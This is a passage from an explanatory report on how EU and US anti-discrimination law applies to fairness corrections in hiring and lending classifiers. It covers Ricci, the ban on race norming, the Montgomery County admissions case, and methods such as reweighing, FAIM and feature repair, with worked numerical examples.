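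Hacker argues that whether a disparity is justified should depend on its source. He considers it generally unjustified if it comes from mistakes in building the model, such as bad labels or an unrepresentative sample. He considers it justified if the groups really differ in the quality that matters and the data come close to reality. This distinction seems sensible, but it is difficult for a rejected applicant to apply, because the disparity looks the same in both situations and the applicant needs the training data to tell them apart. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's information about the hiring process, although a refusal to disclose it can help to raise a presumption of discrimination.

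Hacker proposes using the powers of data-protection authorities as a remedy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process personal data fairly, and Hacker argues that unjustified discrimination is unfair processing. An authority could then audit a company's data and model and fine the company for any unjustified discrimination it found.

*Algorithmic Discrimination under EU law* (Calvi, 2018) summarises a debate in which the legal scholar Gloria González Fuster called fairness a "false friend", a word with different meanings in data protection and anti-discrimination law. A company that processes inaccurate data may treat people unfairly without discriminating against anyone. The GDPR's list of specially protected data also leaves out gender. Hacker replied that the EU's advisory group of data-protection authorities had itself connected fairness with discrimination.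 He admitted that the GDPR also does not cover anonymous training data.

González Fuster is right that the concepts differ, but an authority can still investigate a model that treats one group badly. The more serious limit is that an audit only supplies evidence. It might show that the labels are managers' opinions, for example, but a judge would still have to decide whether the employer's benefit outweighs the harm.

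### Moving scores part of the way

Some researchers have tried to turn this balance into a number. In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) proposed the continuous fairness algorithm, which adjusts scores after a model has produced them. It moves each group's scores a fraction θ (from 0 to 1) of the way towards a common distribution.

The method uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics. Picture a group's scores as a pile of sand spread along a ruler. Optimal transport reshapes this pile into another in the way that minimizes the sum of the squared distances the grains move. When each person has a single score, the grains stay in order. The lowest score in one pile becomes the lowest in the other, the middle score becomes the middle, and so on, so in practice the method matches percentiles. The common distribution is the pile that minimizes this sum across both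 groups, with each group weighted by its size. Each of its percentiles is the weighted average of the two groups' scores at that percentile.

Suppose A makes up 60% of applicants and B 40%. The 80th-percentile score, which beats 80% of one's own group, is 70 in A and 60 in B. The common value is then

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66

and a person's new score is

(1 − θ) × old score + θ × common value

With θ = 0.5, the member of B moves from 60 to 63 and the member of A from 70 to 68, so the gap between them falls from 10 points to 5. With θ = 0, the scores stay the same, which fits the assumption "What You See Is What You Get". With θ = 1, both people score 66, which fits "We're All Equal".

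People keep their rank within their own group, but their order relative to members of the other group can change. Suppose A is 10 points ahead at every percentile. With θ = 0.5, everyone in B gains 3 points and everyone in A loses 2. A member of A who scored 64 drops to 62, behind a member of B who rises from 60 to 63. Treating people differently by group in this way may itself be unlawful, whatever the value of θ.

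Zehlike and colleagues connect θ to proportionality, noting that a larger disparity is harder to justify. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by narrowing a gap, even if it doesn't close it. They suggest choosing θ so that the result satisfies the four-fifths rule, and they report that legal scholars assume a similar threshold of 75% in Europe, although European courts have not adopted any threshold.

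The effect of a given θ on the impact ratio is also easy to misjudge. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the employer selects the top 31.5% of all applicants. The ratio is 0.28 before any adjustment and rises only to 0.56 with θ = 0.5. The employer would need a θ of about 0.8 to reach a ratio of 0.8. If it selected only the top 5% with the same θ, the ratio would fall to about 0.66. A regulator therefore couldn't hold the disparity at a chosen level by setting θ alone, because the disparity also depends on the share of applicants selected.

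Zehlike and colleagues tested the algorithm on the admission-test scores of 21,792 American law students. Among the 500 highest scorers, black students' share was less than a fifth of their share of the data with θ = 0, and about equal to it with θ = 1. The method did less well on 100,000 invented people in six equal groups. With θ = 1, every group should have the same scores and so a proportional share of places at any cut-off, but the most disadvantaged group reached 80% of its proportional share only when the cut-off admitted 91,000 people. The algorithm works less well for groups that are small or whose scores vary little, and Zehlike and colleagues advise against it when a decision-maker will accept only the first 10 to 100 people, as in a great deal of hiring.

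### Interpolating between three criteria

The continuous fairness algorithm does not use information about who is actually qualified. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that does, called FAIM ("fair interpolation method"). FAIM compromises between the three criteria that Kleinberg and colleagues proved incompatible: calibration, equal scores across groups for qualified people, and equal scores across groups for unqualified people.

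FAIM works as follows:

1. Make a calibrated version of each group's scores, by replacing every score with the share of people in that group with that score who turned out to be qualified.
2. Make another version in which unqualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and a further one that does this for qualified people.
3. Choose three weights that add up to 1. Use them to average the three versions at each percentile, and move the original scores to the result.

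Suppose that at one percentile the calibrated score is 0.40, the version that equalises scores for unqualified people gives 0.52, and the version that equalises scores for qualified people gives 0.58. With weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the new score is 0.20 + 0.182 + 0.087 ≈ 0.47. The mixture normally satisfies none of the three criteria exactly. It could make all three worse, although Zehlike and colleagues never saw this happen.

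Their main experiment used 100,000 invented loan applicants in two groups of about equal size. About 84% of the advantaged group and 16% of the disadvantaged group were creditworthy, and the original model greatly exaggerated this difference. In the results below, the false positive rate is the share of uncreditworthy people whom the model approved.

| Weights | Accuracy | False positive rate, advantaged group | False positive rate, disadvantaged group |
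|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 85.2% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| Calibration only | 88.5% | 56.0% | 3.2% |
| Equal scores for unqualified people only | 87.9% | 39.2% | 1.6% |
| Equal scores for qualified people only | 86.5% | 91.8% | 7.4% |
| One third each | 88.3% | 56.0% | 5.7% |

With equal weights, the model wrongly refused 45% of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group, down from 99%. Accuracy also rose, mainly because the original model was so bad. These error rates still imply an impact ratio of only about 0.15. (The paper's text gives 0.097, which does not match its table.) Approving exactly the creditworthy applicants would produce a ratio of 0.19, and none of FAIM's three criteria targets a higher ratio.

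The gains were smaller on real data. When applied to the COMPAS scores of criminal defendants, FAIM reclassified only people with a score of 5, at the cut-off. Accuracy for these people rose from 47% to 53% with equal weights. Zehlike and colleagues recommend abandoning the model because they see little point in turning random guessing into "fair random guessing".

They also tried FAIM on the product rankings of Zalando, an online fashion retailer where several of them worked. The original ranking missed 98.8% of the relevant products from little-known brands and 76.2% of those from prominent ones, a gap of 22.6 points. With equal weights, the gap fell to 17 points. With calibration alone, both miss rates fell, but the gap grew to 41.8 points because the rate for prominent brands fell much further. The choice of weights can therefore determine whether a method intended to be fair narrows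 or widens a disparity.

For small loans, Zehlike and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.5 on calibration, 0.35 on equal scores for people who would repay and 0.15 on equal scores for people who would default. They reason that wrongly refusing a small loan does more harm than wrongly granting one. For large loans, they would reverse the order of the last two weights because a default is more damaging. This reasoning explains which of the two weights should be larger, but not why the larger one should be 0.35 rather than 0.25.

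They also argue that courts will have to accept reasonable trade-offs between the criteria, because the law cannot demand the impossible. This does not follow, because the law does not require any of these three criteria.

### Whether the balance can be automated

Wachter and colleagues object to fixing such values in advance. They call the European courts' case-by-case approach "contextual equality" and argue that developers who choose a metric and a threshold and "freeze" them in code take over a power that belongs to judges. Weerts and colleagues argue similarly that the law is not a decision tree, since its interpretation changes over time and equality law serves several purposes, from distributing opportunities to protecting dignity, which may call for different kinds of equality. They want developers to focus less on the right value of a metric and more on why a particular distribution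 is right and who should bear the burdens of inequality.

One reply is that someone makes the choice anyway. A company that leaves its scores alone has in effect set θ to 0, usually without telling anybody or giving a reason. *Beyond Incompatibility*, by Zehlike and colleagues, points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but does not explain how to trade one against the other. This leaves the matter to developers. If they have to write down a parameter, a regulator or a claimant can at least see and challenge it. Wachter and colleagues' own warning about companies that pick flattering metrics supports this reply. *Discriminatory AI and the Law* (2022) calls on lawyers and computer scientists to develop methodological standards together.

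The reply is right that a stated θ is better than an unstated one, but stating θ discloses only the size of the correction. Other choices, such as the label and the cut-off, may matter more. A precise number can also look more scientific than the reasons for choosing it.

Adjusting a parameter for a whole group is also a poor substitute for examining individual cases. In the British pandemic grants, raising every woman's payment by some fraction of the gap between women and men would have given extra money to women who had never taken maternity leave, and too little to many who had. The better solution was to correct the profits of those who had taken leave. The same is true of Deliveroo's riders. In both cases someone had to notice what was wrong with the data, which neither θ nor FAIM's weights would have revealed.

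### Who may set the parameter

In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike and colleagues say θ should ideally be chosen through broad democratic debate, and perhaps by legislatures. An impartial body would then transform the scores before the decision-maker saw them. The body could be a private firm, as in financial auditing, or a government agency. They acknowledge that either might have conflicts of interest or be influenced by the companies it supervises. No such body exists, so for now the employer or its software vendor would set θ, and a judge might review it years later.

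They sensibly recommend a low θ when the scores are reliable and a high one when there is reason to suspect bias. They also recommend a higher θ for decisions that shape people's future, such as university admission or housing, and a lower one for decisions that mainly reward past performance, in which they include job applications. A lower θ for job applications is hard to reconcile with EU law, which protects people on more grounds in employment than in any other area. A first job also shapes a person's future at least as much as a loan does.

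An employer who sets θ to correct for bias is making a factual claim that it can test. In the example where A is 10 points ahead throughout, θ = 0.5 gives a member of B with 60 the same new score as a member of A with 65. If the correction is right, people like these should do the job equally well. The employer can check this after hiring with a measure that leaves little room for prejudice, such as parcels delivered or errors made. If the members of B do better, θ is too low, and if they do worse, it is too high. But an employer may choose θ because it thinks B should have a larger share of the jobs regardless of the scores. Performance data cannot settle whether B should, and a legislature has a much better claim to decide that than a software vendor.

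## When a correction may itself be discrimination

An employer that narrows a gap by adjusting each group's scores gives people with the same original score different results because of their race or sex, which is close to the definition of disparate treatment. Milder corrections raise the same problem to a lesser degree. A developer needs data on group membership to tell whether a disparity has shrunk, and anyone who acts on that data is making a choice with race or sex in mind.

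The legal risk depends mostly on when the developer uses the trait. In American employment law, the possible uses rank roughly as follows:

| Use of the trait | Example | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring disparities | Comparing selection rates by race after the classifier has run | Very low |
| Choosing between models | Training two models without race and preferring the one with an impact ratio of 0.75 to the one with 0.60 | Fairly low, but some lawyers object to the motive |
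| Training only | Penalising gaps between groups during training, then scoring applicants without knowing their race | Unsettled |
| Deciding about a person | Requiring a score of 0.70 from group A and 0.60 from group B | Very high |

Measurement is safe for employers, but lenders often have to estimate the trait they want to check because, outside home loans, federal rules generally forbid them from asking applicants about race or sex.

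### Ricci and the strong basis in evidence

The leading case on corrections is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2009). In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. The ratio on the captain exam was 0.59. The city could promote only from the top of each list, and no black candidate ranked high enough for any of the vacancies. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed sued for disparate treatment.

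The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take a race-conscious step to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The low pass rates alone were not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. An employer that discards its classifier's results solely because the impact ratio is 0.60 therefore has evidence of a disparate impact, but not the further evidence that *Ricci* requires.

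The Court also distinguished between changes made before and after a test. It wrote that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity, but it was much less tolerant of later changes. The written exam counted for 60% of the result and an oral exam for 40%, and black candidates would have done better with weights of 30% and 70%. The Court saw no evidence that the alternative weights were equally valid, and added that switching to them after the exam could well have been illegal in itself.

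This distinction permits a developer to reweight features before anyone applies. A developer who scores this month's applicants, dislikes the racial pattern and reruns the same applications through a new model is in much the same position as New Haven. The distinction is hard to apply to software between these two cases because companies retrain their models regularly, and each new version comes after one batch of applicants and before the next. The sensible reading is that an employer may change the model for future applicants but should not reverse decisions already announced. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo* (2013), a federal appeals court similarly found that replacing a police promotion exam as part of a general overhaul was unlike the conduct ruled unlawful in *Ricci*.

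The Court also tried to protect employers that use such results. It said that if black candidates sued New Haven for using them, the city could reply that it would have been liable for discarding them. A black firefighter sued over the 60/40 weighting anyway, and in 2011 an appeals court let the case proceed. An employer can therefore be sued either for using a test's results or for discarding them.

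### The ban on adjusting scores

A separate rule prohibits group-specific cut-offs. In the 1980s the US Employment Service tested job seekers for employers and found that average scores differed widely between racial groups, with black people scoring about one standard deviation below white people. It responded by reporting each person's percentile within their own racial group. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a black applicant with the average score for black applicants would have been reported at the 50th percentile, and a white applicant with the same score at about the 16th.

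Congress ended this practice, called race norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under Title VII, an employer may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The continuous fairness algorithm also matches percentiles across groups, and the statute has no exception for a small θ.

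Courts have not settled whether every classifier is an "employment related test". A game that measures attention probably is one, but a program that ranks résumés is a harder case. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline on work by the psychologists Paul Sackett and Steffanie Wilk, describes the ban as "open to interpretation". According to the outline, an employer may consider group membership if this makes a test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. The statute's text contains no such exception, so an employer who relied on it would take a considerable risk.

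### The college admissions ruling

In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*. The universities had counted race as one factor among many to build a diverse student body. The Court found the universities' goals too vague for judges to measure and held that the programmes violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That guarantee binds public bodies, and Title VI applies the same standard to private universities that take federal money. A public university that used race as an input to an admissions classifier would now almost certainly lose in court.

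Private employers come under Title VII instead, so the ruling does not directly bind them. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 allow some voluntary affirmative action in employment, but the current Court may not preserve them. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a 2023 concurrence that Title VI and Title VII use nearly the same words, and the Office of Legal Counsel has suggested that later decisions undercut the earlier ones.

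The Court said less about measures that do not classify individuals by race. *Affirmative Action After SFFA* argues that the ruling did not "end affirmative action" and mainly restricts how universities may consider an applicant's racial identity. But Chief Justice Roberts repeated an old maxim that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Much of the debate about fairness constraints is now about how far that maxim extends.

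### The case that bias-aware design is lawful

Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers are too quick to treat every race-conscious step in building a model as affirmative action. Suppose a developer finds that a model predicts badly for black applicants because the training data contain few of them, and collects more data on black applicants. The developer has considered race, but nobody has lost a job as a result. Kim also stresses that no applicant is entitled to a particular model. Many models could do the work, and until the employer picks one, no applicant has a result that can be taken away. By contrast, the firefighters who sued in *Ricci v. DeStefano* had already studied for and passed an exam when New Haven discarded the results.

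The third step of a disparate impact case supports Kim on the choice between models. An employer can lose at that step for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so it would be odd if adopting one voluntarily made the employer liable for disparate treatment.

Deborah Hellman goes further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that using race to decide which other features to consider need not be disparate treatment. Some features predict well for one group and badly for another. If frequent changes of address predict trouble repaying for white borrowers but not for black ones, a model that knows race can ignore that feature for black borrowers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted something similar for sex in 2016, when it allowed the use of COMPAS risk scores that took sex into account to improve accuracy.

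The argument is attractive but risky in employment. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not require women to pay more into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average, because an accurate generalization about a group did not excuse treating an individual differently. Hellman's model also requires each person's race as an input when it makes a decision, which is the most open to legal challenge of the four uses.

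Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) accepts that training under a fairness constraint is race-aware, but argues that it should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores, because the constraint shapes the model before there are any results to alter. That seems right as a reading of the statute. The paper also claims that some public bodies could justify such constraints under the Constitution as a remedy for past discrimination. This claim has been harder to defend since 2023, because a public body would now need to point to specific, identified violations, not just a general history of inequality.

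### The case that the motive is enough

Like the Office of Legal Counsel, Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, treats a neutral rule as discriminatory if someone chose it for a racial result. Under the long-standing precedent Somin relies on, once a plaintiff proves an unconstitutional motive behind a neutral policy, the government has to show that it would have adopted the same policy anyway. A public body that trained a classifier under a fairness constraint would find that nearly impossible, because the constraint exists to produce a different model and its purpose is written in the code.

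When the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about selective schools in Boston, Alito (2024) dissented, objecting that lower courts had dismissed the claim "despite overwhelming direct evidence of intentional discrimination". Those courts had considered only whether the alleged victims were still doing well as a group. The objection is strong, because if officials choose a rule in order to admit fewer Asian American pupils, the fact that many still got in is a poor defence.

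Wanting to reduce a disparity is a different motive from wanting to exclude a group, even if the arithmetic is the same. In *Race-Neutrality, Baselines, and Ideological Jujitsu After Students for Fair Admissions*, the legal scholar Michael Dorf argues that courts can still distinguish good purposes from invidious ones when the means are neutral. He adds that the previous policy is the wrong baseline for measuring harm. On that view, group A is not wronged merely because its invitations fall from 225 under the old model to 210 under the new one. The Supreme Court wrote in its 2015 housing decision that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a policy. How the present Court would treat a policy with a racial target is much less certain.

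### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to hear a case that bears on this dispute. It concerns four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. From 2017 the county compared pupils' aptitude test scores with those of pupils at schools with similar poverty levels, and considered whether a child already had academic peers at the local school. Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), representing the parents who sued, report in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the Asian American share of invitations to one science programme fell from 45.6% to 31.5%.

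When the pandemic made the aptitude test impractical, the county replaced this process with a lottery. Pupils enter the lottery if they score at or above the 85th percentile on a standard test, again compared with pupils at schools of similar poverty. According to the parents' figures, a pupil from one of the richest schools had to reach about the 93rd percentile of the whole district in mathematics, while a pupil from one of the poorest had to reach the 60th. This is a group-specific cut-off, with groups defined by school poverty instead of race.

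The county denies any racial purpose. *Brief in Opposition* (Barley, Sagar and McKay, 2026) describes a race-blind lottery that officials adopted because of COVID-19. It says that test scores have no effect once a pupil is in the draw, and that other officials had adopted the earlier process for other reasons. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2022 because Asian American pupils made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied, and because the complaint did not plausibly show a discriminatory motive. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, affirmed in February 2026 on the first ground alone.

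Appeals courts disagree about that ground. The First and Fourth Circuits require a group to show that it fell below a benchmark such as its share of applicants. The Second Circuit allowed a claim against New York City even though the number of Asian American pupils admitted had risen in some years, reasoning that a discriminatory policy is not lawful just because it works badly. The Third Circuit has since accepted other kinds of proof as well. Barley and colleagues reply that all four courts require some disparate impact and that the county would win in any of them.

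In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court will decide only whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool". The parents had asked more broadly whether they needed to show any disparate impact at all before a court considered intent. Their brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the county's on 19 January 2027. KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions* says a ruling is expected by the end of June.

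### What a ruling would mean for fairness constraints

The applicant-pool benchmark strongly favours fairness constraints. In the running example, group A makes up 60% of applicants and 71% of those selected. The alternative model selects 210 people from A and 105 from B, which lowers A's share of those selected to 67%. Equal selection rates would lower it to 60%, the same as A's share of applicants, so a developer who narrows the gap and stops at demographic parity can never push A below its share of the pool. If the county wins, a public body that used such a model could defeat an equal protection claim without any court examining its motives.

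If the parents win narrowly, judges will have to look at those motives. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) notes that such a ruling could revive the lawsuit, but the parents would still have to prove intent. The Poverty & Race Research Action Council, a civil rights group, expects that a lower court could still uphold policies like the county's even if the county loses on this question (PRRAC, 2026). The purpose of a fairness constraint would then matter a great deal. A developer who had simply set a target ratio of 0.8 would find it harder to deny racial balancing than one who could show that the constraint corrected old labels that understated group B's performance.

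The justices could also go further and rule that any neutral policy adopted to change racial outcomes needs the same justification as an explicit racial preference. PRRAC worries that they might, or that separate opinions might invite later cases. Such a ruling would make it unlawful for most public bodies to train a model under a racial fairness constraint, and would cast doubt on even choosing between two models.

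Any of these outcomes would affect private employers indirectly, because the case is about the Constitution. Under Title VII, a rejected applicant can already sue for disparate treatment without showing that their whole group did badly. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* nonetheless describes possible consequences for employment, and judges do apply reasoning about intent from constitutional cases to employment cases, and vice versa. Until the ruling, a private employer that trains a classifier under a constraint should record the error it believes it is correcting and its evidence for that error.

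### Hair length as a proxy

Out of legal caution, developers have moved towards methods that use the trait in training but withhold it from the classifier when it makes decisions. *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley, 2018) found that these methods can produce strange results.

In one example, an invented employer has always hired on work experience alone. Women in the data average about 5 years of experience and men about 11, so the employer hires far more men. The data also include hair length, which is irrelevant to the job but tends to be longer among women. A classifier trained to equalise selection rates, but not given applicants' sex when it scores them, learns to give higher scores to applicants with long hair.

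The correction can hurt a woman it was supposed to help and reward a man for resembling women. Suppose the old rule was to hire anyone with at least 8 years of experience. The new rule adds 0.2 to years of experience for every centimetre of hair and hires anyone who scores at least 10. The old rule would have hired a woman with 9 years of experience and 3 cm of hair, but the new one rejects her because she scores 9.6. It hires a man with 6 years and 25 cm, who scores 11, and would also hire a less experienced woman with those same numbers.

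Lipton and colleagues also show that if the other features reveal group membership completely, a flexible enough model can reproduce separate treatment of the groups without receiving the trait. If the features reveal it only partly, the model sorts people within each group by how typical of the group they look. Separate cut-offs for men and women would avoid this, because they preserve the order of experience within each sex. Lipton and colleagues prove that such cut-offs also lose the least accuracy for a given reduction in the gap. Using them makes it clearer that the employer is treating men and women differently.

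If the developer of a hiring model first removes features with no plausible connection to the job, such as hair length, the constraint can only change the weight of relevant ones, like experience and qualifications. It will still reorder people within each group, but for reasons an employer can defend. This works less well in general, because most real features are partly relevant and partly proxies for a protected trait. A pupil's rank within a poor school is evidence of both talent and race, which is why the two sides in Montgomery County can describe the same rule so differently.

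Congress has also banned, for employment tests, the solution that Lipton and colleagues show to be the most accurate, so an American employer has to accept some of the inefficiency they identify. The employer should check who loses under the new model as well as how the group totals change. The hair-length model would be hard to defend in any case, because an employer that knowingly used hair length as a proxy for sex would invite a disparate treatment claim and could hardly call hair length a business necessity.

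### Positive action in Europe

In European law, neither good intentions nor accuracy is a defence for using separate cut-offs. Direct discrimination requires no intent, and in *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of actuarial data.

A racial motive can still turn a neutral rule into direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read. The Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons connected with ethnic origin. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply to a developer who trained a model to help a minority, since the company was accused of burdening one.

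Such a developer might rely on positive action, an exception that lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected trait. The directives permit these measures but do not require them, so a private employer first has to check what its national law allows. The Court of Justice has set the limits mostly in cases about women in public employment:

- In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man where women were under-represented.
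- In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances.
- In *Badeck* (2000) it allowed a guarantee that qualified women would be called to interview.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a preference for women who were sufficiently qualified but less qualified than a rival man.

When a classifier decides who gets the job, a lower cut-off for group B looks a lot like the preferences in *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson*, because it is automatic and can put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one. The employer could argue that the scores understate group B's ability and that the candidates are really equal, but it would need evidence. After *Badeck*, there is more room to use a lower cut-off when the classifier only chooses whom to interview, particularly if a person then assesses everyone individually.

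### Permission to use sensitive data

European developers also need legal permission to hold data on protected characteristics. The GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can check for disparities by sex or age under the ordinary rules. To check for ethnic disparities, it needs an exception. Consent is one, but it is doubtful in hiring because applicants may not feel free to refuse.

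The AI Act's original Article 10(5) made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The processing must still be strictly necessary. A company must first establish that it could not detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

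The permission in Article 4a concerns only data protection and does not authorise anyone to treat applicants differently. An employer could rely on it when using ethnicity data to find that its classifier underrates a group and to retrain the classifier, but not when looking up the next applicant's ethnicity to choose a cut-off.

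## Training a classifier to meet the target

The classifier in the running example selects 225 of group A's 600 applicants and 90 of group B's 400, an impact ratio of 0.60. Suppose the employer wants a ratio of at least 0.80. A developer can change the training data, the training procedure, or how the employer turns the model's scores into decisions. Using race or sex while training a model is less legally risky than using it while deciding about an applicant. However, an employer that bought its classifier may be able to change only how it uses the scores.

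### Reweighing the training data

The simplest method leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe it as reweighing. The developer needs each person's group and label, and gives each record the weight

(share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / (share of people with both)

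The numerator is the share of people who would be in the group and have the label if the two were unrelated. In the example, 60% of applicants belong to A and 42% are qualified, so the expected share of qualified members of A is 25.2%. The actual share is 30%, so each qualified member of A gets a weight of 25.2/30 = 0.84.

| | People | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 300 | 252 | 0.84 |
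| A, unqualified | 300 | 348 | 1.16 |
| B, qualified | 120 | 168 | 1.40 |
| B, unqualified | 280 | 232 | 0.83 |

The computer then multiplies each person's loss by their weight and adds up the results. In the weighted data, 42% of each group counts as qualified.

The weights work partly through proxies. For example, if applicants' features suggest a 50% chance of being qualified and also reveal their group, the chance in the weighted data becomes 0.84/(0.84 + 1.16) = 42% for a member of A and 1.40/(1.40 + 0.83) = 63% for a member of B. The classifier can therefore treat people much as separate cut-offs for each group would, even though it never receives anyone's group.

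For training programs that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders propose resampling the data. The developer draws 168 qualified members of B from the 120 available, using some twice, and 252 of the 300 qualified members of A. In a variant called preferential sampling, the developer duplicates or drops the records of borderline people first.

Another of their methods, "massaging", changes the labels, using a ranking model to pick the people whose labels are easiest to doubt. In their example of ten job applicants, employers accepted four of five men and two of five women. Changing one man's acceptance to a rejection and one woman's rejection to an acceptance makes the acceptance rate three of five for both groups. In the running example, the developer would have to relabel 48 people in each group. Relabeling is reasonable if the labels are a biased manager's opinions, but it falsifies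 the data if they record real performance.

Reweighing guarantees balance only in the weighted data, but the classifier will be used on unweighted applicants. Suppose it selects 60% of qualified people and 15% of unqualified people from each group. In the weighted data, both groups have a selection rate of 33.9%. Among the actual applicants, 50% of A and 30% of B are qualified, so the selection rates are 37.5% and 28.5%, a ratio of 0.76. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) accordingly notes that although reweighing was designed for demographic parity, the paper's own method could produce the same weights when aiming for equalised odds.

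Reweighing can also improve the figures for one group by making another worse off. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested this on simulated patients, for whom a positive prediction brings extra care. In one set of simulations, a group making up 20% of the population had an illness rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. Reweighing narrowed the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. Its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

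The labels in these simulations were correct. Ionescu and colleagues point out that if doctors had under-recorded a group's illness, reweighing might partly correct the error. In hiring, reweighing may likewise help the employer find people it used to overlook if B's labels are too low, but it will cause the employer to miss some qualified members of A if A's members really are qualified more often.

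*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) gives a loose mathematical guarantee for reweighing data that lack many of one group's positive examples. The guarantee depends on α, the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. However many examples are missing, a classifier's reweighed loss on the incomplete data is between α²/4 and 4/α times its ordinary loss on the complete data. In the applicant example, α is 120/300 = 0.4, so the reweighed loss could be anywhere from 1/25 of the ordinary loss to 10 times as much.

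A newer method, from *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025), changes some people's recorded group and leaves weights and labels alone. The developer records some favoured-group members with a good label as members of the other group, until the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no variables, reaches zero. In the example it starts at about 0.20, and the developer would have to record 83 of A's 300 qualified members as members of B. A second version searches for a different number of people to re-record, to offset the effect of proxies. Since only the recorded group changes, the method can only work if the classifier takes group membership as an input. An American employer would therefore have to use race or sex when deciding about applicants, which is the riskiest way to use them.

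### Repairing the features

Feldman and colleagues change the features so that they no longer reveal the group. For each feature, such as a test score, the method works as follows:

1. Find each person's percentile within their own group.
2. Look up the value at that percentile in every group and take the median (with two groups, the midpoint).
3. Replace the person's value with that median, and train the classifier on the new values and the original labels.

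In an invented example, women average 550 on an admission test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so the repair gives both a score of 625. The repair keeps the order within each group, so a classifier can still prefer stronger candidates to weaker ones.

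A full repair may remove too much useful information, so Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial repair, which moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its repaired value. The continuous fairness algorithm does the same with final scores.

A developer can choose λ using the link that Feldman and colleagues found between the impact ratio and the error in guessing people's group. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends it to any ratio. If *s* is A's selection rate and *r* is the impact ratio, the average error is

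1/2 − *s*(1 − *r*)/2

For the current classifier, with *s* = 37.5% and *r* = 0.60, this is 42.5%. At a ratio of 0.80, it would be 46.25%. The developer can raise λ until no available method predicts the group from the features with an average error below 46.25%.

A full repair gives each individual feature the same distribution in both groups, but combinations of features can still differ. Suppose half of each group scores high on a maths test and half scores high on a writing test. In group A, the same people do well on both tests, while in group B, everyone who does well on one does badly on the other. Repair would leave the scores on both tests unchanged, but an employer that requires high scores on both will select half of group A and nobody from group B.

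The method also needs features whose values have a natural order, and Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered features from their experiments. An employer that wanted to use applicants' previous occupation, which has no natural order, would need another way to handle it.

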